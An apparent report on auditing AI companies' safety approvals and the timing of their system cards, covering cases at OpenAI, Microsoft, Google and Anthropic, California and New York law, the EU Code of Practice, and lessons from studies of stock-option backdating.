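Microsoft's admission makes the order of events fairly clear, although the letter gives no exact dates from which to calculate a gap. Bing users in India had access to a model the panel had not yet approved, and testing a search engine is hard to describe as an emergency. It is less clear whether the panel ever approved the test retroactively. The lawmakers wrote that Microsoft had used an early version "prior to safety approval", which implies that some approval came later. That approval was retroactive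 if it covered the Indian test itself, but if it covered only a later version for a wider launch, the test remained unapproved.

The test also reached the public through Microsoft's product. An auditor who listed only OpenAI's own launches would have missed it, even though both companies had agreed to use the same panel.

The 2023 dispute over GPT-4 Turbo was about whether the model needed the panel's approval at all. By Hagey's account, Altman told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the legal department had said it did not. Murati checked with the general counsel, who denied saying so. If the general counsel was right, OpenAI would have had no basis for skipping the review.

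Lawyers may well have discussed the model without giving a ruling, so both men could have been sincere. A company can avoid such disputes by treating each exemption as a formal decision, with a written reason, a date before launch and someone authorized to grant it. The auditor can then test exemptions as strictly as approvals. Under the second version of the Preparedness Framework, the SAG makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, so a verbal assurance from the chief executive or a lawyer would no longer be enough.

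The lawmakers asked Altman to detail every time an OpenAI product had bypassed safety protocols, and the circumstances, if any, in which a bypass would be allowed. They also wanted a flowchart of who could veto a release and who could overrule a veto. OpenAI's later framework sets out who can overrule whom but does not list past bypasses.

The approving body has changed since the GPT-4 episodes. According to the letter, OpenAI was still describing a Deployment Safety Board in 2024 that would approve the deployment of models above a certain capability threshold. The decision-making rules in the second version of the framework do not mention that board. An auditor would need the board's minutes to examine a 2022 release, and the leadership's record of its decision to examine a release under the second version.

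### Anthropic's three-day lapse

Anthropic found a much smaller lapse when it reviewed its first year under its own policy. It reported the review in October 2024, when it published a new version of the policy, and the account is still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic had to evaluate its models every three months, and the most recent round had finished 3 days late.

The lapse depended on when a round counted as finished. A reader commenting on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a LessWrong forum post, understood the old policy to require each round to finish within three months of the previous one finishing. That is awkward for testers who cannot know in advance how long a round will take, and the reader presumed that it had caused the delay. The reader took the new policy to count from when a round starts.

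Counting from the start of each assessment is easier to follow but weakens the guarantee. If one assessment takes two weeks and the next takes six, and they start six months apart, their results arrive six months and four weeks apart. The commenter thought the change very reasonable, but pointed out that Anthropic could no longer quite claim to complete an assessment at least every six months.

Anthropic said the extra days had let its teams improve their methods of drawing out the model's abilities, which led to better evaluations. It also clarified the definition and lengthened the interval from three months to six. A rushed test can make a dangerous model look harmless, so a better test was worth a delay of three days on an interval of about 91. A sceptic could still reasonably object that the company dealt with a missed deadline by doubling it.

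The review found three other shortfalls that a comparison of dates would not have revealed. Anthropic had changed one of its autonomy tests without updating the policy. Some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. In one area, the tests were not explicitly designed to establish the safety margin that the policy described. Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. The omitted techniques seem more worrying than the delay, because leaving them out could have led testers to underestimate the model's capabilities.

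Anthropic concluded that it needed a better process for tracking compliance. Its current policy commits it to regular internal reviews and a roughly annual third-party review of whether it followed its main procedural commitments. The third-party review focuses on procedure, not on whether the decisions were good, so it would be well suited to checking whether approvals came before launches.

Staff can also report a suspected breach, anonymously or by name. They can go to the RSO or to at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint concerns the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, document its findings and protect the person who reported. It updates the board on reports every quarter, or promptly if it has substantiated a breach that involves a material safety risk. In that case it "may" also tell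 the public. An employee who noticed a launch without approval could therefore bring it to the board's attention, but outsiders might never hear of it.

AIWI, which works on whistleblowing at AI companies, noted in a commentary that the channel covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic handles other misconduct under separate policies, which were not public when AIWI wrote. Anthropic released an updated version of the policy behind the channel to staff in February 2026 and to the public in March, adding more reporting channels and a way to make informal inquiries about possible violations. An employee who is unsure whether a launch needs approval, as Murati was about GPT-4 Turbo, could use that informal route to ask before the model is released.

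## When a safety document is on time

To judge whether a safety document was late, an auditor or watchdog needs to know which rule applied on the release date and who was supposed to receive the document, as well as the documentation lag. Release A, the invented model whose card came 7 days after its public launch, would miss the deadline in California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) if the law covered it. The 2023 White House commitments set no deadline, so the card would not be late under them.

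### What fixes the due date

| Rule | Public document due | Owed to a government | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (July 2023) | No date | Nothing with a deadline | None |
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | No date | Details too sensitive to publish | None |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | When a model launches | Whatever the laws below require | Up to $1 million in California |
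| SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Before or at deployment | Summaries of risks from internal use | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Before or at deployment | Summaries of risks from internal use | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | No date, and only if necessary | Full report by market launch, or up to 15 business days later | None in the Code itself |

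The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) comes closest to setting a deadline in its introduction, which describes a duty to make products safe before introducing them to the public. Publishing the results of risk assessments is part of that duty, so a critic could conclude that the results are due by launch. A developer could answer that the numbered commitment about reports gives no date.

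The developer's reading fits the wording better, but the critic's reading fits the purpose, because the companies acknowledged that users should understand the known capabilities and limitations of the systems they use.

The promise also applies only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and its examples include GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "current" means July 2023, the promise covers almost every major model since. If the frontier moves with each release, a model needs a report only when it is more powerful than everything already on the market. The companies intended these commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, so a developer might now argue that SB 53 has replaced them. That argument seems weak, because SB 53 is a state law and the companies made the promise to the federal government.

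The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) dates the Seoul commitments to 21 May 2024, and more companies had joined by February 2025. Signatories promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it. They also promised to report publicly on capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses, but did not say when. Nolan and Kahn explain that a company may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal too much sensitive commercial information, but should still share them with its home government.

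A company can also set its own deadline. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI commits to publishing details of its risk assessments in system cards or other reporting "when a model launches". This commitment is no longer purely voluntary in California, because OpenAI has designated the document as its framework under SB 53, and a large developer that fails to follow its own framework faces the same maximum penalty as one that publishes nothing.

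Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new frontier model. The law does not define "concurrently". A lag of 0 days is consistent with the law, but a company that released a model at 9 a.m. and published the report at 6 p.m. would struggle to call the two events concurrent.

A system card satisfies the law if it contains the required information. Every frontier developer must give the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions, among other basic facts. A large developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved.

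Only large developers face the civil penalty, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, but the maximum is the same whether a card is one day late or never published.

New York copied California's deadline. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for each violation after the first. The act sets a daily fine for lateness, of $1,000, only for the statement of a developer's identity and ownership. The state's new AI office can consider further publication requirements, so New York's rules on timing may become more detailed than California's.

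### Reports that only a regulator sees

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has the most detailed timetable of the six, but for a report that the public may never read. Its safety chapter requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office access to a Model Report by the time they place a model on the market. They may redact the report only where national security law requires.

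The signatory may deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company supplies an interim report without delay. In the interim report, the company must justify its view that the risks are acceptable, list the conditions under which that justification would fail, explain how it decided to go ahead, and describe any changes to the wider risk landscape. The detailed test results and the description of the safeguards can come later.

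The allowance therefore covers only the paperwork. A signatory must still complete a full risk assessment before placing the model on the market, so a company that used all 15 days would have a late report but should still have a positive review gap.

The Code requires much less disclosure to the public than to the AI Office. Signatories publish a summarised report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and the Code sets no deadline for it. They don't have to publish one for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a suitable reference model. A company could therefore meet every deadline for the AI Office without having published a report that customers could read.

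The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as signatories, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the list. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act.

California and New York also collect summaries of risk from internal use, but the public cannot see them because they are exempt from both states' public records laws.

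An internal auditor should record when the company delivered each regulator's report separately from the documentation date, which covers only the public document. Otherwise the company could use an on-time filing with EU regulators to excuse a late card.

### Documentation lags since 2024

The lags below start when members of the public or paying subscribers could first use the model. Lags given in days come from dated records, and those given in weeks are approximate.

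| Model | Release stage | Release date | Documentation date | Documentation lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Public launch | May 2024 | August 2024 | About 12 weeks |
| Deep Research (OpenAI) | First subscribers | February 2025 | February 2025 | About 3 weeks |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Free public access, as "experimental" | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | Public launch | 16 April 2025 | By 17 April 2025 | 0 or 1 day |
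| Grok 4 (xAI) | Public launch | July 2025 | August 2025 | About 6 weeks |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think upgrade (Google) | Google AI Ultra subscribers | 12 February 2026 | 19 February 2026 | 7 days, if it ran Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Consumers, in the Gemini app | 19 February 2026 | 19 February 2026 | 0 days |

The Gemini 3.1 Pro card's date comes from Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company's index of its safety documents. The o3 row comes from *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025), which reported on a Thursday that OpenAI had launched the two models the day before and had published a technical safety report for them.

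A company can review a product's safety without publishing a document about it. OpenAI launched Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, without a system card. When Transformer, a weekly AI newsletter, asked about safety testing, OpenAI supplied some information, which is evidence that it had done some testing. This doesn't change the documentation date, because other users can't consult a reply to one journalist.

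Punctuality varies within companies as well as between them. OpenAI was about three weeks late with Deep Research and on time with o3 two months later. Google was 22 days late with one flagship model and on time with another, Gemini 3.1 Pro, eleven months later. A single lag is therefore weak evidence of a company's habits. SB 53 should not be credited for the punctual Gemini 3.1 Pro card either, since OpenAI was on time in 2025 without the law.

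### The Gemini 2.5 Pro case

When Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, it advertised the model's lead on common benchmarks and published nothing about safety tests. Transformer reported that week that the word "safety" did not appear in Google's announcement, and argued that the White House promise clearly applied because Google described the model as state of the art.

On 2 April, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the model had undergone internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations before its release, and that a report and model cards were "forthcoming". On 3 April, according to PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the company had not published a card because it considered the release "experimental". The two statements are compatible if Google meant to publish the documents once it stopped calling the model experimental.

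The promises offer little support for the "experimental" defence. The White House commitment covers "all new significant model public releases within scope", with no exception for experiments, and anyone could use Gemini 2.5 Pro for free. Google promoted the model as its most capable, which makes it hard to maintain the company's best available argument, that an experimental release is not "significant".

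Google seems to have applied the idea before. The index of model cards has no entry for Gemini 2.0 Pro, only a note that Google released it "as an experimental model only".

The card published on 16 April was six pages long. By then, Google was calling the model a "preview" and making it widely available to college students in the United States. A spokesperson told Kahn and Nolan that it was "inaccurate" to suggest Google had gone back on its commitments. The company said it would publish a more detailed technical report when it made the final version of the model family fully available, and that it would publish such reports "once per model family".

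The longer report seems to have come out in late June. Nolan says it came "months after the full version was released", but Google was still calling the model a preview on 17 April, so the gap was at most about ten weeks. The report came about three months after the March launch.

A member of the UK Parliament asked the government for its assessment of Google's compliance with the Seoul commitments. According to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), the minister Feryal Clark answered on 7 July that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements, and that the UK AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, was in discussions with the major developers, including Google DeepMind.

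In the open letter of 29 August, 60 UK lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They also objected to the thin card, the lack of detail about outside evaluations and Google's refusal to confirm whether government bodies had taken part. Google replied that its models undergo rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception.

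The reply left out when those checks happened. Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK institute only after the release on 25 March. The institute could still find problems for Google to fix, but its findings could not have influenced the decision to launch. Google also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis among its outside testers, but TIME's account does not make clear when those three got access.

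Whether Google broke the Seoul commitments depends on which promise is meant. Google can reasonably defend the date of the card, because the promise to report publicly has no deadline. Giving the UK institute late access is not a clear breach either, because signatories agreed to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", and Google's home government is the US government, not the UK's.

The complaint about secrecy is stronger. Signatories promised to explain how outside actors, including governments, take part in assessing risks, if they do at all. In April, Fortune asked Google whether the UK or US institutes had evaluated the model, and the company did not answer. An update to its documentation mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. Google named them only when TIME asked, after the lawmakers' letter.

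### Bankston's two explanations

Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, offered two explanations for the late and thin card. Google might not have finished its safety testing before the release, or even by mid-April, which would mean the review itself was late. Or it might have finished the testing and adopted a policy of withholding the results until the model was available to all Google users, in which case only the publication was late.

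Google said on 2 April that its internal evaluations were complete before release. This counts against the first explanation, but it is only the company's account of its own conduct.

The UK institute's late access gives the first explanation limited support, because it means at least one outside evaluation had not begun by launch day. But Google may never have made its launch depend on that evaluation, and a developer can complete every test its framework requires and still invite more testers afterward. Determining whether anything Google's rules required was missing on 25 March would require the internal record of the approval and a list of the tests behind it.

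The second explanation fits more of what happened later. Google announced that the full report would come with the final version, and it published a longer report in June. The "experimental" defence also assumes that a public document becomes due when a product reaches a certain stage. But the strict form of the explanation fails, because Google published a card in April while the model was still a preview. A more accurate version is that Google released a short card under public pressure, or as an intermediate step, and held the detailed results for the final version.

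Both explanations can also be partly true, because a company that ties its report to the final version has less reason to finish writing up its tests by the preview. Gemini 2.5 Pro's documentation lag is 22 days under either explanation, so outsiders could not use it to choose between them.

### Thin cards, revised cards and exempt models

A card can appear on launch day and still tell readers very little. Meta's card for Llama 4 was public by 9 April 2025, soon after the launch, and was about as short and sparse as Google's six-page document. Comparing dates would heavily favour Meta, although readers learned roughly as much from either document.

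If the first model card lacks required contents, the auditor should record both its date and the date of the first document that includes them. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the first date is 22 days after release, and the second is about three months after release if the longer report supplied what was missing. The second date is easier to determine under SB 53 than under the voluntary promises, because the law lists what a report must contain. A large developer that published a card on launch day without the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments would not have met the law's deadline.

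A developer may also revise a card after launch, and public indexes do not always preserve the date of the first version. Google DeepMind's index has a single column for the date the company "published or updated" each card, and it gives 27 June 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Counting from launch to that date gives a lag of 94 days, instead of the 22 days to the first version.

The effect of a revision on the lag depends on its content. If Google corrects a typo, the lag stays the same. If it adds the results of tests that it ran before launch, the revision date is when readers first received information that the company already had. If it documents a new version of the model, that version has its own lag, counted from its release.

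The EU Code has explicit rules for revised reports to the regulator. When a company deliberately changes a model enough to require an updated Model Report, it must finish the report and the risk assessment behind it before putting the change on the market. It must give the AI Office access within five business days of approving the update internally. Each update needs a version number, a date and a list of changes, which would prevent most of an auditor's confusion over the Gemini 2.5 Pro card.

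A developer can avoid the deadline by deciding that a model falls outside the rule. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it launched GPT-4.1 without a safety report and with no plan to publish one. It said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat it on many benchmarks.

The argument has some merit. OpenAI published a safety report for the stronger o3 and o4-mini in the same week, so readers could learn about the worst risks from its newest models. Someone who wanted to misuse a model would also gain little from choosing the weaker one.

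But comparing GPT-4.1 only with o3 leaves out GPT-4o. Kahn and Nolan point out that OpenAI promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose evaluation had found certain risks below the level that would have blocked its release. Nobody outside the company could tell whether GPT-4.1's extra capability took it past that level. A model that is weaker than o3 on many benchmarks may also be stronger on some dangerous tasks or have worse safeguards.

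Under the White House commitments, OpenAI's position depends on which models GPT-4.1 is compared with. GPT-4.1 would need a report if the test is whether it surpasses the models of July 2023, but probably not if it has to surpass the best model on the market. SB 53's test is instead the amount of computation used in training, so a model isn't exempt just because its developer has a stronger one, though outsiders rarely know that amount.

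The EU Code comes closest to accepting OpenAI's reasoning, with its category of "similarly safe or safer" models. A company that relies on this category must justify doing so in its Model Report, so the AI Office has a record of the exemption.

GPT-4.1 has no documentation date, so its documentation lag can't be calculated. A watchdog should list it as undocumented, with OpenAI's reason beside it. Leaving it out of the table would improve the company's average lag, and entering a zero would imply that OpenAI published a system card on release day.

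Google's plan to publish a full report once per model family raises a similar problem. Bankston feared that Google might not publish separate results for versions it had fine-tuned for work such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the base model. California and New York let each developer decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report, so a developer could class a specialised version as a minor change, release it without a document of its own, and still be on time.

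## How far a date can be trusted

A review gap or a documentation lag is only as reliable as the two dates used to calculate it. Whether an auditor can trust a date depends on who controls the record and how easily that person could change it. The auditor also has to know which event the date marks, because even a record that nobody can alter may mark the wrong event.

### Records inside a company

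The table ranks the records that an internal auditor might use, from the hardest to alter to the easiest.

| Record | What it dates | Where the date comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment and access logs | When a model version began answering a group's requests | The servers' clock | Companies may delete old logs after a few months |
| Ticketing records | When someone pressed "approve" | The ticketing system's clock | Administrators may be able to edit them |
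| Signed documents | When someone signed | A signing service, or the signer | A signer with a pen can write any date |
| Minutes | When a meeting took place | Whoever wrote the minutes | The writer usually finishes them after the meeting |
| Dates typed into a document | Whatever the author had in mind | The author | Anyone who can edit the file can change them |

Logs are the best evidence of a release date because software writes them automatically. To falsify a launch date by even two days, someone would have to change a great many entries and make them agree with the billing data. Logs don't record approval, and the best evidence for that is usually a ticket, an entry in the software that a company uses to track tasks and permissions.

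An automatic timestamp can still be false if the person signing controls the clock. CPA Ontario's *Settlement Agreement*, between the province's accounting regulator and the accounting firm Deloitte, describes such a case. Until November 2016, Deloitte's software let auditors choose the sign-off date for a working paper, which records a step in an audit. Deloitte then removed that option and had the software take the date from the auditor's computer, so some auditors reset their computer clocks. By May 2018, at least 35 of them had recorded false dates, usually earlier than the real ones, for about 930 sign-offs on 39 audits. They made more than half of these sign-offs after Deloitte had issued its report on the audit.

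Some staff at Deloitte's national office had foreseen that people could backdate work by changing their computers' clocks. They concluded that they could not detect or prevent it, and decided against an explicit warning in case it spread the idea. The firm's leadership learned of the practice from a whistleblower in February 2018. The computers' event logs, which recorded clock changes, went back six months at most. Investigators found most of the cases by reading about 83,000 emails, which would miss any backdating that nobody wrote about. Deloitte agreed to a fine of 900,000 Canadian dollars.

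The auditors said they chose the dates to show when they had actually done the work, but CPA Ontario's investigators found that many of the dates didn't show that either. An auditor who signs late is supposed to record the actual signing date and note when the work was finished. AI developers could apply the same rule to approvals written up after launch.

A developer can avoid Deloitte's problem by taking the time of each sign-off from a central server that approvers cannot adjust. It should also keep its logs for longer than the interval between audits. If audits are yearly and logs are kept for only six months, the auditor would have no logs for launches in the first half of the year.

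Even signed minutes can be false. In April 2007 the US markets regulator, the SEC (2007), accused Apple's former general counsel, Nancy Heinen, of fraudulently backdating stock options. It alleged that Apple had granted 7.5 million options to its chief executive, Steve Jobs, in December 2001 and dated them 19 October. It also alleged that Heinen had signed minutes for a special board meeting on 19 October that never took place. Heinen settled for $2.2 million without admitting or denying the allegations, CFO reported.

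An auditor who doubts the minutes of a meeting needs a record that the writer of the minutes did not control, such as the directors' calendars. A message sent to the launch team on the day of an approval is also stronger evidence than minutes, because every recipient has a copy.

### Public records

Watchdogs have to work from public records, several of which the developer controls. This table lists the records from hardest to easiest for a developer to alter.

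| Record | Who controls it | What its date marks |
|---|---|---|
| Web archive capture | The archive | The page had this content by then |
| App-store version history | The store's operator | A new version of the app, which may not mean a new model |
| Cloud provider's release notes | The cloud provider | The model reached that platform |
| Date in a snapshot's name | The developer, though customers' software relies on the name | The developer's date for that version of the weights |
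| Code repository | The author and the hosting site | A change to some files |
| API changelog | The developer | The model opened to API customers |
| Announcement | The developer | The developer told the public |

Three dates linked to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 span 22 days. Its API name is claude-haiku-4-5-20251001, and Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that the last eight digits are a snapshot date, here 1 October 2025. Anthropic launched the model on 15 October, according to its API changelog, and the cloud platform Heroku (2025) added it on 23 October. If a system card had come out on 15 October, its documentation lag would be 14 days from the snapshot date, 0 from the launch and −8 from the date Heroku added it.

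The launch date is the right one for API customers, and an independent source supports it. The software developer Simon Willison posted output from the model on the same day. Willison (2025) also updated a demonstration program to use it. Heroku's note shows only that the model was out by 23 October, since it also covers Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had launched 24 days earlier.

Snapshot dates are especially misleading because they often match the release date. Sonnet 4.5's name ends in 20250929, and Anthropic launched it on 29 September, so someone who checked only that model could reasonably conclude that the digits give the release date. Anthropic has left the date out of model names from the Claude 4.6 generation onward.

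A snapshot's name is still the best public evidence of which version people were using. Anthropic promises that the weights behind a model ID never change. Some shorter names are aliases, which the developer can point at a newer snapshot. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the company changed the model behind its alias "chat-latest" on 24 June 2026. Anthropic notes that the surrounding software, including its safety classifiers, can change while the ID stays the same, so the system in use may differ from the one a safety committee approved.

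The date on a changelog entry is not necessarily the date of its text, because the changelog's owner can easily edit it later. Anthropic's entry for 13 August 2025 recommends moving to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out 47 days later, so someone must have edited the entry without changing its date. The edit was probably a harmless update to the advice.

Developers also publish dates that software can read. Anthropic defines the "created_at" field in its API as the time the model was released, but may fill it with a placeholder if that time is unknown. The placeholder is an "epoch value", the starting point from which computers count time, usually 1 January 1970. A program that used it as the release date would calculate a documentation lag of more than 20,000 days.

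An announcement may mark only the start of a release. In OpenAI's *ملاحظات الإصدار*, the Arabic edition of its release notes, the entry for 26 October 2026 describes GPT-6.1 Terra as "rolling out" to paying subscribers. That date is the earliest they could have received it, but some may have waited longer.

App-store histories are reliable for app release dates but less reliable for models, because the developer usually runs the model on its own servers and can replace it without issuing a new version of the app. Code repositories have the same flaw as Deloitte's software, since Git, which most of them use, takes the time of a change from the author's computer. The hosting site's record of when the change arrived is more reliable.

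A web archive can prove that a document existed by a certain time but not when it first appeared. Two captures can narrow the date. Suppose a model launches on 8 July. If a capture from noon on 9 July lacks the system card and one from noon on 11 July includes it, the card appeared between 1 and 3 days after launch.

Some trackers check developers' pages frequently. Tech Dev Notes' *OpenAI Docs* (2026) logged a set of changes to OpenAI's developer documentation at 18:27 UTC on 9 July 2026. For Claude Opus 4.5, Releasebot's *Anthropic API Release Notes* lists the publisher's date, 24 November 2025, next to the date Releasebot detected the entry, 25 November 2025. Recording both dates is good practice because the publisher's date may be wrong and the tracker's depends on how often it checks the page.

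### Time zones, revisions and missing days

A model launched at 17:00 Pacific daylight time on 8 July comes out at 00:00 on 9 July in universal time (UTC). If the launch is dated in Pacific time and the model card in UTC, subtracting the dates gives a documentation lag of 1 day, although both may have appeared in the same minute. In winter, when California is eight hours behind UTC, this can happen with launches from 16:00 onward.

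Many cards give a date without a time zone. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) has the line "Published February 5, 2026". That day began at 00:00 UTC if OpenAI was using UTC, and ended at 08:00 UTC on 6 February if it was using California time, so the card could have appeared at any time in a 32-hour window. A one-day difference between two dates without time zones is therefore not evidence that a card was late. Checking whether such a card met California's deadline requires the times of day. An auditor should convert each time to UTC and keep the original beside it.

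Revisions cause larger errors. Every dated entry in Google DeepMind's index of model cards begins with "Updated", so the date shown is only the latest possible date for the first version. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that date is more than two months after the first card came out. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it is 19 February 2026, the day of the launch, so if the index is right, the first card was out by launch day.

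Some dates in the index may be unrelated to a card's contents. Seven cards for Google's Gemma models share the date 25 February 2025, including those for Gemma 1 and its successor, Gemma 2. Google says it used to host its cards on another site, so a bulk move or edit might explain the shared date.

Identifiers inside a card can show which release it documents. Google ran the benchmarks in the April 2025 card on gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25, the experimental version that the public had been using since 25 March. It is therefore fair to count the lag from March, although the card's title, "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview", could support an argument that it was on time for the preview. The card names Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council as the body that made the release decision, but gives no date for the decision.

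The card for Gemini 3.1 Pro is dated only "February 2026", so the documentation lag could be anything from −18 to 9 days. The index narrows this range, and so does a link in the card that happens to contain a web-analytics code, which decodes to 16:17 UTC on 19 February 2026. This timestamp is better evidence than the date on the cover because nobody wrote it for readers. Someone apparently copied the link from a browser at or after that time, so this copy of the card was not finished earlier. Anyone who knew the minute of the launch could check whether this copy could have been ready by then.

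A changelog in the document makes most of this investigation unnecessary. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, is dated 7 April on its cover and lists changes made on 10 April. One change added page numbers, and another clarified that testers had attacked only one key component of a monitoring system. The documentation date stays 7 April, but readers can see that the report's account of a safety test was less precise for the first three days.

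The developer writes a system card's changelog and could leave changes out. The changelog is most useful if the developer also keeps every earlier version of the card online, so that anyone can compare the texts. The changelog should state the time and time zone of the first publication and of each change.

### Backdating and the stock option studies

The best evidence on backdating comes from stock options in the United States. An option gives an executive the right to buy shares later at a fixed price, normally the market price on the day of the grant. If the shares cost $30 when a company decides to make a grant but were $20 three weeks earlier, dating the grant to the earlier day gives the executive an immediate gain of $10 a share. Until 2002, companies often had months to report a grant, so outsiders could not see that the date was false.

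Lie (2004), in *On the timing of CEO stock option awards*, looked for evidence of the practice in share prices. The sample was 5,977 awards to chief executives from 1992 to 2002. Lie classed 1,668 of them as unscheduled, because they did not fall within a week of the anniversary of the previous year's award, and 1,426 as scheduled. For each company, Lie calculated the "abnormal" return, which is the actual return on its shares minus the return that a standard model predicted from movements in the wider market.

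Abnormal returns averaged −3% over the thirty trading days before unscheduled awards, 2% over the next ten days, and almost another 2% over the following twenty. Scheduled awards, which leave less freedom to choose a date, showed a weaker pattern of roughly −1% before and 1% after.

Executives could have produced this pattern with honest dates, by using inside knowledge to ask for options just before good news. Lie tested that explanation by examining the part of each return that came from the wider market, which was also unusually low before the awards and unusually high afterward. Executives may know that their own company's results will be good, but they would need extraordinary skill to foresee the next few weeks of the whole market. Lie concluded that, unless insiders had such skill, companies had set at least some of the dates in hindsight.

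A change in the law provided a stronger test. From 29 August 2002, executives had to report a grant to the SEC within two business days. Heron and Lie (2006), in *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?*, studied 3,735 unscheduled grants made after the rule took effect. Among larger companies, the average abnormal return over the month before a grant shrank from −5.61% to −1.03%, and the return over the following month shrank from 3.67% to 0.99%.

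About a fifth of the executives broke the two-day rule, which let Heron and Lie compare prompt and late filers. They found no significant abnormal returns around grants reported within one day. The pattern appeared in grants reported after two days and was strongest in those reported after four or more. Fear of investors after the Enron scandal would not explain why the pattern survived mainly among late filers, though it might explain a general decline in backdating.

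Heron and Lie (2009), in *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated*, turned the price pattern into an estimate of how common the practice was. They subtracted each share's return in the 20 trading days before a grant from its return in the 20 days after. If nobody manipulates dates, about half of these differences should be negative. If companies manipulate a fraction p of grants, and all of those differences come out positive, the share of negative differences, q, will be half of the remaining grants:

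q = 0.5 × (1 − p), so p = 1 − 2q

In their sample of 39,888 grants, about 43% of the differences were negative, which makes p roughly 14%. Their exact estimate was 13.6%. For the unscheduled grants priced at the market price, where backdating pays best, the estimate was 18.9%. It varied with the two-day rule and with whether the executive obeyed it:

| Grants | Estimated share manipulated |
|---|---|
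| Before the two-day rule | 23.0% |
| After the rule, all grants | 10.0% |
| After the rule, filed on time | 7.0% |
| After the rule, filed late | 19.9% |

The estimates include other kinds of manipulation, such as making a grant just before good news. These seem to have been rare, since the estimate for grants filed within one day was only 0.3%. Heron and Lie also estimated that 29.2% of the 7,774 companies had manipulated a grant at some point between 1996 and 2005.

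### What carries over to AI releases

Outsiders could not run Lie's test on AI releases. Google DeepMind's index listed 53 model cards in November 2026, while Lie's sample had almost 6,000 awards. AI releases also have no equivalent of the share price, which helped reveal false grant dates because the people choosing them wanted days when the price was low. Someone who backdates a safety approval only needs a date before the launch. Honest approvals also tend to fall in the days before launch, because launches wait for them, so a cluster there would not be evidence of backdating. Even with enough data, the test might not identify the offender, because Lie warned that it was designed to find backdating in the aggregate and might be useless for showing which firms had done it.

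The lesson of the two-day rule, that prompt filing leaves little room for backdating, does carry over to AI developers. Once a company has filed a date with someone else, it can no longer choose that date in hindsight. An AI developer could send each approval to an outside auditor or a regulator on the day of the decision. The EU's AI Office will have part of such a record, because it can note when each company's Model Report arrives, but the arrival date is not the approval date.

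Filing also needs enforcement. The University of Michigan's *Executives continue to play dating games with stock options* describes a study of more than 638,000 grants made after the rule took effect, in which nearly a quarter of executives still reported late and about 10% were more than a month late. But late filings are visible. An internal auditor can similarly measure the delay between the date claimed for each approval and the time when a system outside the approvers' control first recorded it. The auditor can then examine the longest delays first.

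A developer that wants to keep its approvals secret can send an outside party a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a document. Changing one letter of the document produces a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the document from it. The outside party stores the hash with the time it arrived. If a dispute arises, the developer produces the approval, and anyone can recalculate the hash to check that the document existed, in exactly that form, by that time.

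The hash does not prove that the approval was genuine or that the approver had the authority to give it. A dishonest company could also prepare one document approving a launch and another rejecting it, send both hashes, and later produce whichever document suited it. The outside party should therefore count the hashes it receives and require the company to account for every one.

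## Running the comparison inside a company

An internal auditor can compare the dates of every model a company released in a year, because the company holds all the records. The auditor finds the rule that applied on each date, lists every release, matches each one to an approval and calculates the gaps between their dates. The people responsible for an apparent exception can then explain it, with evidence, before the auditor classifies the exceptions and reports them to the board.

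In this invented example, an auditor starts work in January on a developer's releases from the previous year. Until 30 June of that year, the company's safety committee had to approve a model version and its safeguards before the public could use it. From 1 July, the committee also had to approve a version before selected partners could use it. Throughout the year, the company had to publish a system card by the time it publicly launched each new model.

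### Finding the rule for each date

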